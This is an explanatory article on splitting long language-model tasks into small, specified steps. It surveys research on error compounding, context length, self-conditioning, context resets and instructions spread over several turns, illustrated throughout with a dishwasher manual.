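# Splitting long language model tasks into small, specified steps

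## What it means to split a task into specified steps

Task splitting, also called task decomposition, is a way to do long tasks with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A person or a program divides the work into smaller units, writes down what each unit must produce, and sends the units to the model one at a time, often starting a new conversation for each. People use the method for software, long documents and other work in which many small decisions must be consistent. They split tasks this way because a model that works for a long time in a single conversation tends to lose accuracy and contradict what it wrote earlier.

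A technical writer producing a 40-page dishwasher manual can attach the engineers' notes and ask the model to write the whole manual in one request. Or the writer can first outline 20 sections of two pages each, then make 20 requests, each with the outline, the relevant notes and an exact description of what that section must contain.

### How a model writes

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77. The loop repeats until the output is complete. In symbols,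 the model computes $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of token $w_i$ given all the tokens before it, which include both the user's words and the model's own output so far.

The model never goes back to revise a token in this loop. It can write a correction later, but the wrong tokens stay in the text it uses to compute the next tokens.

The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next output, including its own earlier output from the same reply or from previous turns in the conversation. OpenAI tells developers that each generation request is "independent and stateless", meaning that by default nothing carries over from one request to the next. A chat program gets the effect of memory by sending the earlier exchange again with each request. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) writes the context at turn $t$ as $C_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2,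 a_2, \dots, u_t)$, where each $u$ is a message from the user and each $a$ is a reply from the model. Because the program assembles the context for every request, it can also assemble a different one, and most techniques for splitting a task depend on this.

A context window is the maximum number of tokens that one request can hold, counting the input, the output and any reasoning the model generates before it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for newer Claude models, which can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output in a single request. The 40-page manual is roughly 20,000 words, or somewhat under 30,000 tokens, so it fits easily in one request, and the reason to split it has to be quality rather than space. By page 40, the model has already written some 26,000 tokens. If the request and the notes took up 2,000 tokens, more than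 nine-tenths of the context is the model's own text.

A task's length in tokens is also a poor guide to how many successive decisions or actions it requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running AI systems, calls this number the task's horizon and distinguishes it from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. The manual is small for a modern context window, but writing it takes hundreds of decisions about what to name a part, where to put a warning and what the reader already knows by page 12.

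### Steps, specifications and resets

A step is one part of a split task, with a stated input, a stated output and a test of completion. If the task is to write a manual, one step might be to write section 7, "Cleaning the filter". Its input might be the outline, the parts list and the engineers' notes on the filter, and its output two pages of numbered instructions. The test could be that every part name matches the parts list and that the warning to switch off the power comes before the first instruction. Step size, or granularity, is how much of the task one step covers, which could be anything from a paragraph to half the manual.

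A step's specification is everything the model receives about what the step must produce and under what constraints. "Write section 7" is a specification with very little detail. An engineer at Anthropic who used Claude to build web applications got much more detailed specifications by having two instances of the model negotiate a "sprint contract" before either wrote any code. One instance proposed what it would build and how to verify success, and the other reviewed the proposal until they agreed. For one unit of a video-game maker, the contract contained 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

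The harness is the program around the model. It controls what input the model gets, when the model is called and what happens to its output. Chen and colleagues say it includes the control loop, the tools, the memory and the logic for retrying after a failure. A harness can be simple. A technical writer who copies each finished section into a file and pastes the next request into a new chat does the same job by hand.

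A context reset discards the accumulated context and starts again from a fresh prompt. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary so that the same session can continue. After a reset, the model has only the text or files that the harness passes to it, which are called the handoff note. For the manual, a handoff note could list the terms settled so far and the warnings that the reader has already met. The writer can read and correct a handoff note, but this is not always possible with compaction. The version that OpenAI offers developers produces an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to interpret.

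Coherence means that the parts of an output agree with each other, with the instructions and with earlier decisions. The manual loses coherence if the same component is called the "lower filter" in section 3 and the "sump screen" in section 7, even though each section would be fine on its own.

### The general scheme

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give a compact notation for all of this. Suppose that a task consists of $s$ elementary steps, the smallest actions worth treating separately, and that each call to the model covers $m$ of them. The harness then makes $s/m$ calls, and $m$ is the step size. Starting from the initial input $x_0$, each call works as follows, for $i = 0, 1, \dots, s/m - 1$:

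$$r_{i+1} \sim M(\phi(x_i))$$

$$a_{mi+1}, \dots, a_{mi+m} = \psi_a(r_{i+1})$$

$$x_{i+1} = \psi_x(r_{i+1})$$

The template $\phi$ combines the current state $x_i$ with the specification to form a prompt. The model $M$ generates a reply $r_{i+1}$ by sampling, so the reply is random. One extractor, $\psi_a$, takes the $m$ requested actions from the reply, and another, $\psi_x$, takes the starting state for the next call.

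Meyerson and colleagues applied the scheme to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. With $m = s = 1{,}023$ there is no splitting, and the model writes out the entire solution in one reply. With $m = 31$ there are 33 calls. With $m = 1$ there are 1,023 calls of one move each, an extreme known as atomic decomposition. (At that extreme, and with repeated votes on every move, their system finished a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million moves without an error.)

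When a task is split into small steps, the model must also report the state after each step, which adds a chance of error at every handoff. A model that solves the puzzle in one reply only has to list the moves. In the version with $m = 1$, the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It must return both the next move and the resulting position, because the next call has no other record of where the disks are.

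Each of the manual's twenty sections can count as an elementary step, so $s = 20$. Writing the whole manual in one call gives $m = 20$, one call per section gives $m = 1$, and four calls of five sections each give $m = 5$. The manual fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because no short text determines the rest of a half-written manual the way the position of the disks determines the remaining moves in the puzzle. Whoever builds the harness has to decide whether $x_i$ contains all the finished sections, a summary of them or just a list of terms, and that choice limits how well section 14 can agree with section 3.

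The notation also shows the calls as a single chain, but they don't have to form one. In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model draw up a graph of sub-tasks and their dependencies. In planning a trip, for example, the search for flights does not depend on the search for attractions, so each gets its own standalone specification. Each sub-task receives only the results of the sub-tasks it builds on and the record of its own work so far.

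### From word puzzles to jobs of several hours

Prompting methods built on this idea appeared in 2022, when prompts usually had to fit within about 2,000 tokens, and were tested on problems that now look tiny. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model first list the subproblems of a question and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. One test was to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". On lists of twelve words, a version of GPT-3 was right 74.0% of the time with this method and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model examples of worked reasoning and lets it answer in one pass. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave every kind of sub-task a separate prompt with its own examples.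 They compared this to a software library, in which a "decomposer" prompt calls on "handlers", and a programmer can debug one handler or replace it with an ordinary search engine without changing the others. Work since 2025 concerns much longer tasks, such as the million moves of Meyerson and colleagues or the programming sessions of several hours that the engineer at Anthropic ran. The growth is recent, and in most categories of the survey by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the papers date from 2026.

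### Four changes that usually come together

Replacing one call that writes all forty pages of the manual with twenty specified calls changes four things. The model does less work per call. It has a fuller specification, because somebody had to write the outline and say what belongs in each section. It starts each call with a fresh context that doesn't include the pages it has already written. And a person or a program can check each section before the next one depends on it. If the manual gets better, any of these changes could be the reason.

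Each change is possible without the others. The writer could spend an afternoon on the specification and still ask for all forty pages in one reply. The writer could also request two pages at a time within one long chat, which reduces the work per call while the context keeps growing. Published methods combine the four changes in different ways, and results for one combination may not apply to another.

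| Method | Work per call | Specification | Context | Check between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | One subproblem | Shared worked examples | Grows with each answer | None |
| Decomposed prompting | One sub-task | Separate prompt and examples for each kind of sub-task | Separate for each handler | None by default |
| Iterative restart | As many moves as the model chooses | Full strategy | Fresh, from the current position | None |
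| Atomic decomposition | One move | Full strategy | Fresh, from the current position | None in the basic form |
| Million-move Hanoi system | One move | Full strategy | Fresh, with the current position and previous move | Voting, and rejection of suspect replies |
| Claude application builder | One feature | Negotiated contract | One session with compaction | Separate evaluator |
| AC3 | The whole reply | Rebuilt from the user's messages | Fresh after a detected fault | Audit of earlier replies |

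*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) introduced iterative restart in experiments designed to separate the effects of some of these changes. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. Every condition had the same puzzle description and winning strategy, so a difference in specification cannot explain the results. In the single-shot condition, the model writes the full solution in one reply. In iterative restart, the model goes as far as it chooses, and the harness then opens a new call from the position reached. Atomic decomposition allows one move per call. Comparing single-shot with restart mostly shows the effect of a shorter context. Comparing restart with atomic decomposition is harder to interpret, because atomic decomposition both limits each call to a single move and removes the remaining history.

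Khot and colleagues had tried a different control, writing out their whole procedure for a letter puzzle (list the words, number the letters, pick the right one, join the results) as one chain-of-thought prompt. This gave the model the same method in a single call, but separate calls still did better, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the difference. The handler for each step also had its own examples, independent of the larger puzzle, so less work per call, a cleaner context and better instructions are all still possible explanations.

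AC3, the system in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, keeps the task whole and changes the other three things. Before the assistant replies, a separate model extracts a specification from the user's messages alone and compares the assistant's earlier replies with it. In the version that resets, if the model finds a fault, the harness replaces the conversation with the specification and any earlier work the model judged correct.

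### Splitting the work and splitting the instructions

Splitting a task into specified steps is different from giving the instructions bit by bit over a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied such conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and measured an average performance drop of 39% across 15 models. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Nobody could complete the task before the last message, so a model that answers early has to guess, and its guess then becomes part of the context.

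The same paper also tested translation, with a different result. Two models were given a ten-sentence German document, two sentences per turn, and scored no worse than when they were given the whole document at once. The paper attributes this to each turn being a complete task in itself. It adds that the score is poor at detecting problems that span a whole document, so the test is weak evidence about whether the translation was consistent from beginning to end.

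In the manual example, someone splits the work by requesting section 7 and including its notes, its parts list and the test for whether it is complete. If they instead request the whole manual, then send "add safety warnings" and, ten messages later, "this is for the 240-volt model", they have only split the instructions, no matter how short each message is.

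## Why output gets worse as one context grows

A long task in a single context can go wrong for three reasons. First, more steps mean more chances for error, even if the model is equally reliable on every step. Second, a long context lowers the model's accuracy on each step. Third, the model becomes more likely to make mistakes once the context contains some of its earlier ones, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. A fresh context can help with the second and third problems, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps. Accuracy also drops when a user gives the instructions bit by bit, for a separate reason related to the specification.

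### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each section of the dishwasher manual right 97% of the time. The chance that all twenty sections are right is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. If per-step accuracy is $p$, the chance of getting through $t$ steps without an error is $p^t$. To find how many steps the model can complete with probability $s$, set $p^t = s$ and solve for $t$:

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

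(Here $s$ is a probability, not the number of steps as in the scheme for the Tower of Hanoi.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and point out how steep it becomes near perfect accuracy:

| Per-step accuracy | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
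| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the task length at which a model has even odds of success is roughly $\ln 2/(1-p)$, so a model that makes a tenth of the errors can do tasks ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% would have this effect, but it would raise the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

The formula makes strong assumptions: every step has the same accuracy, an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and any error ruins the task because the model never repairs it. Real tasks break these assumptions, so success can be more or less likely than $p^t$ implies. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, the other runs are clean, and the model finishes the whole task more often than the formula predicts. If one error leads to others, per-step accuracy falls as the run goes on.

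Under these assumptions, splitting a task doesn't make it more likely to succeed. At 99% per-step accuracy, a single call of 69 steps succeeds about half the time. If the same steps are split into three calls of 23, each call succeeds 79% of the time, and the chance that all three succeed is $0.79^3$, still about half. Splitting helps only if fresh contexts raise the per-step accuracy $p$, or if something catches errors between calls.

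*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculation with invented rates to illustrate how much catching errors can matter. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% do. The paper also looks at repair in practice, using 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents (models that act through tools) work together. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. The findings are also limited because a language model, Claude, did the annotation.

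A constant failure rate once seemed to fit real work quite well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to a set of research-engineering tasks, measuring each task by the time a human would need. On this model an AI agent has a half-life, like a radioactive element. In February 2026, after a new analysis of such data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for a more flexible curve. If $T$ is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

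$$2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant. For the agents in the data, $k$ is about 0.6, so the failure rate is highest early in a task and then declines. This matters when short steps must almost never fail. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant rate implies that it completes nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. With $k = 0.6$, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Ord adds that a different curve fits the data slightly better and makes the task length for 99% success 20 times as long, so the true figure is very uncertain.

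The data on failure rates compare different tasks, and the long tasks that agents complete may be the ones with easy steps. A declining failure rate therefore doesn't mean that agents become more reliable as they work. To find out how accuracy changes within one context, researchers need to keep the difficulty fixed and change only the context.

### Longer contexts lower accuracy

Long inputs can make a model's answers worse even when it can retrieve the relevant facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short maths problems, multiple-choice questions, programming exercises and simple sums, put the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B,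 a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2% compared with the short versions.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One of their examples gives $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = x_1$, and asks for $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. Without padding, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that $x_2$ equals 100 and then concluded that it couldn't answer because it didn't have the value of $x_2$.

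They then masked the padding, so the model couldn't use it and only the distance between the facts and the question remained. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score for adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% to 47%. Distance can't be the whole explanation either. When the facts and the question were together at the end, after 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, another small open model. Du and colleagues connect these losses to earlier findings that training gives models a bias about positions in a text.

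The commercial models tested mostly lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o dropped from 87.8% to 80.8% on the maths problems and made no mistakes on the sums. Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the maths problems with the spaces than without them.

Their remedy is effectively a context reset. The model first recites the relevant facts, and a new request then contains only those facts and the question. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on maths problems padded to 26,250 tokens. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a test that required searching through documents. The method depends on the model finding the right facts, which is harder in a real pile of engineers' notes than in an experiment that always puts them in one block.

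Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compares a wider range of 18 models. (Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has some interest in the case for short contexts.) In one test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All of them did better with the short version. Letting a model reason first improved its scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. This test doesn't isolate the effect of length as well as the one by Du and colleagues, because the long version also requires finding the relevant parts. The Claude models lost many points by answering that the information was missing.

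Both experiments mainly use long inputs that the model didn't write, whereas most of the context in a half-written manual is the model's own output. Another Chroma test is closer to that situation because models had to copy out a text that repeats one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" in a long row of "apple". Every model copied less accurately as the texts grew from 25 to 10,000 words. On a text of 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it needed some fresh air and might go to the beach. The task is too easy for difficulty to explain the failures. But the input and output grow together, and the model's early mistakes stay in its context, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning.

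*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's work on one problem interferes with its work on the next. The researchers put several unrelated competition maths problems into a single request and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. These models were trained to reason at length, so the context before the last problem consisted mostly of their own reasoning. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus held up better, although to save money the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four.

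They also measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While three of the open models worked on a fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and later layers still went to the first three. This is consistent with old work interfering with new work but doesn't prove it, since some attention to irrelevant text may be harmless. Some replies also reached the limit of 128,000 tokens and were counted as wrong, so the limit may explain part of the decline.

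### How errors in the context lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the correctness of earlier work affects later output, which the interference test doesn't show. In their task, every step is equally hard. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The model doesn't need to plan, because the user chooses the word for each step, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

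The first test used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and made them answer without any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the share of flawless runs fell below half within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy $p$ would fall below half that soon only if $p$ were about 95.5% or less, which doesn't fit well with an almost perfect first step.

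Accuracy fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline came from new errors. In separate tests, models looked up numbers or added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. They struggled when they had to do both and keep a total.

To separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with replies in the same format that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and this part of the loss comes from length. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The number of earlier turns was the same each time, so length can't explain the additional loss.

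Larger models handled length much better. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in a prompt. The model produces a likely continuation of its context, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

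Asking the model to check its previous total before each new step helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks took up so much space that the models ran out of context sooner. Another remedy was to remove history, so that the model saw only its most recent turns. The fewer turns Gemma3-12B saw, the longer it stayed accurate. Removing history shortens the context and also removes earlier errors, so this result can't show which mattered more. Removing history also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total and the next word.

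Evidence from more realistic tasks supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. For example, one agent in a simulated web shop got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after an edit had failed. Difficult code could explain both the first failure and the later ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the first failure caused the others.

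The survey *The Horizon Gap* describes a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated vending-machine business, with runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear connection with how full the context window was, so length alone doesn't explain them.

### Models that reason before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

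Two explanations are plausible. Thinking models get additional training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the answers. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to those answers. Running a thinking model in this setup is therefore already a little like splitting the task, since the harness deletes most of the model's text after every turn.

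Thinking also let models do much longer tasks in one reply. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and measured how many a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If accuracy per addition were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,940. Even in 2025, when these were the leading models, a harness that gave GPT-5 one addition per call would have made some 2,000 calls to do work that usually fitted into one.

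A sum is an easy long task, though, because the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and thinking let them complete substantially longer chains.

Thinking doesn't protect a model from errors in its own reasoning. According to *FoE* (2026), once a wrong value or assumption appears in a chain of reasoning, the model often reuses it and makes further errors as a result. When the model reviews its work, it often changes the wording but keeps the wrong value. The paper also finds that the first solution in a chain of reasoning tends to be the best. If these findings hold, the running-sum result covers errors in the answers of earlier turns, but a model can still condition on an error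 it made earlier in the same turn.

### Tests from 2026

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested newer models on questions about videos, in conversations where a new clue contradicts the model's earlier answer. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer in 29% to 65% of such turns, and four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so in 14.7% to 29.4%. The model's own earlier replies cause both this repetition and new errors, though the two problems aren't quite the same. For one small model, LLaVA-Video-7B, masking its earlier replies recovered 22 percentage points of accuracy, while an explicit statement from the user that the answer was wrong recovered only 1.

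*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents its result as evidence against pessimism about compounding and self-conditioning. In its experiment, a model computes MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. If the accuracy per step, $p$, were constant, it would have to be about 99.65% to give a 50% chance of finishing all 196 steps. However, the harness made the arithmetic reliable by sampling operations more than once and comparing the answers, so the experiment also shows the benefit of checking.

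Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that a single wrong number in a model's history can make later numbers wrong too, a kind of damage that the running-sum experiment doesn't count. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, numbered the 400 records of a ledger as it processed them and made no counting errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Serval then changed one number in the model's history to one that was ten too high, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Every later number was wrong, but the model still added one each time, so each later step was correct by the standard of Sinha and colleagues. When each new message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs recovered, typically after one step.

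When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. It also lost count in all 20 when the added text was a list of the codes it had already seen, which should have helped it recognise duplicates. This is a reason to keep handoff notes short and to state in them the values that the next step has to carry forward.

Agents that act on files and databases also face the problem that removing an error from the context doesn't correct the saved data. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured what share of the next few open entries, usually including the wrong one, the new model got right. It got 66%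 right when given a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, and 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value but left the wrong one in the saved data. The new model then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history still showed the error.

This experiment shows that a clean context can be worse than one with errors in it. If section 7 of the manual gives the wrong water pressure and is already in the file, a model is less likely to fix it in a new chat that doesn't mention the error than in one with a note about it. The experiment doesn't measure how strongly GPT-5.5's or Claude Sonnet 5's own mistakes affect their later output, because the wrong value was always still in the plan and the errors came from other models.

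### Which causes splitting can address

| Cause | Models that answer directly | Models that reason first | Part of splitting that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Errors build up quickly | Errors build up slowly | Checks between steps |
| Length of context | Large losses in small models, small ones in the largest | Clear losses in open models, smaller in commercial ones | Fresh context with only the necessary facts |
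| Own earlier errors | Losses at every size tested | None in Qwen3 on the running sum, but errors persist within one chain of reasoning | Fresh context with a corrected state |

The case for resets is strongest for small open models that answer directly, since both longer contexts and their own earlier errors make them less accurate. A very large model without reasoning can handle 100 short turns if the history is correct, so correcting its earlier output may help as much as removing it. There is less evidence that length or earlier errors hurt the strongest models that reason before answering. Splitting still helps them mainly by providing a place to check the work, although very long contexts may be different. Whether splitting is worth the additional calls depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the context fills up, and there is a cost model for this.

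The technical writer can adapt the experiment by Sinha and colleagues to find out which cause affects the manual. The writer requests section 14 in three ways: after the thirteen sections as the model wrote them, after the same sections with all mistakes corrected, and in a new chat with only the outline, the notes and a list of settled terms. If section 14 is better after the corrected sections than after the originals, the model's earlier mistakes were making it worse. If it is better still in the new chat, including the thirteen sections made it worse even without mistakes. The writer should repeat each request several times, because a single reply can be good or bad by chance.

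## What a complete specification adds to each step

A fresh context helps only if the opening request is complete. If the request leaves something out, the model can only respond with a clarifying question or a guess. Much of the evidence on how such guesses hurt results comes from experiments in which a user supplies the instructions in pieces.

### Cutting one instruction into several messages

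Laban and Hayashi took instructions that work well as a single message and split them into shards, short messages that together carry the same information. In the snowball problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt each hour, so he needs five hours to reach 60. The sharded version has five messages and mentions the melting only in the last. After four messages, a model has the rate and the target and can calculate an answer of three hours, which is wrong, although nothing in the conversation so far shows that.

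GPT-4o proposed shards for 600 instructions, and the researchers checked and edited them. GPT-4o-mini then played the user, revealing at most one shard per turn and rewording it to fit the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards, so the model could replace a wrong early answer later without penalty.

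The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through the instructions ten times in each of three conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The models received the original instruction in the first condition, the shards one by one in the second, and all the shards as a list in one message in the third, which tested whether the rewording alone does any harm.

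When the models received the shards together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Spreading the same shards over several turns made every model worse on every task, with an average loss of 39%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions.

Repeating each instruction ten times also showed how much the results vary. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores for one instruction, then

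$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is how much worse it does on a bad one. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on chance. With the temperature set to zero, which makes a model pick the most probable token each time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of about 30 points when the instruction was spread over several turns, compared with less than 7 when the original instruction was in one message.

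Reasoning before answering didn't help either. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Thinking had removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, but there the model always had the information it needed for its next reply.

### What goes wrong in these conversations

Laban and Hayashi found in the logs that models answer too early. On Python and maths, conversations in which the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored an average of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models also patch their earlier wrong answers instead of starting again, so the answers get longer with each attempt. Even the Python functions that ended up correct were 27% longer than those written from a single message.

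Models also neglect the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn of the summary task, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest turn and 8% to those from the second or third. Finally, longer replies are associated with worse results. On database queries, the conversations with the shortest replies averaged 43.8 and those with the longest 31.3. Laban and Hayashi suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

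These are correlations, some more convincing than others. The comparison by length ranks runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain it, but they could affect the comparison by timing, which mixes easy and hard instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it changed the behaviour through training. Llama-3.1-8B learned to wait during the intermediate turns and to answer in the last turn as it would have if the whole instruction had come in one message. Its accuracy on sharded instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training changed both habits at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from waiting.

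### Which pieces a model can finish

Using fewer, larger pieces didn't solve the problem. Laban and Hayashi merged the shards of 31 instructions so that the same task came in one to eight messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two messages, and the drop was similar with eight.

Restating the earlier messages recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% with all the shards in one message and 59.1% with one shard per turn. It reached 65.3% when each new message repeated everything the user had said so far, and 76.6% when a final message listed it all again. That final message contained the whole specification, so most of the remaining 14-point loss probably came from the earlier turns, which included the model's own premature answers. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate their requirements, then take the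 result to a new conversation. A harness can do something similar by rebuilding the conversation from the user's messages.

Translation was the exception, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document just as well when given two sentences at a time. The summary task also supplied its source material in pieces, two documents per turn, but GPT-4o's score dropped from 23.9 with a single message to 10.6. (The scoring is strict, so even the single-message score is low.) A model can translate new sentences without changing its earlier translation, but new documents can require changes to any line of the summary.

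Laban and Hayashi hypothesize that the effect of splitting a task depends on whether the model can finish each piece without information that arrives later. They also suggest that performance suffers most on tasks with many requirements. They didn't test the same task split both ways, into pieces that can be finished independently and pieces that can't, so their support comes from comparing different tasks.

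A step can meet this condition and still depend on earlier steps. Section 7 of the dishwasher manual may build on section 3, because section 3 already exists and the harness can include it. But section 7 fails the condition if nobody has decided whether the manual covers the 240-volt model. If the writer can't decide that in advance, it is better to postpone the sections that depend on it than to request them and correct them later.

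### What has improved since

The researchers later repeated their test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

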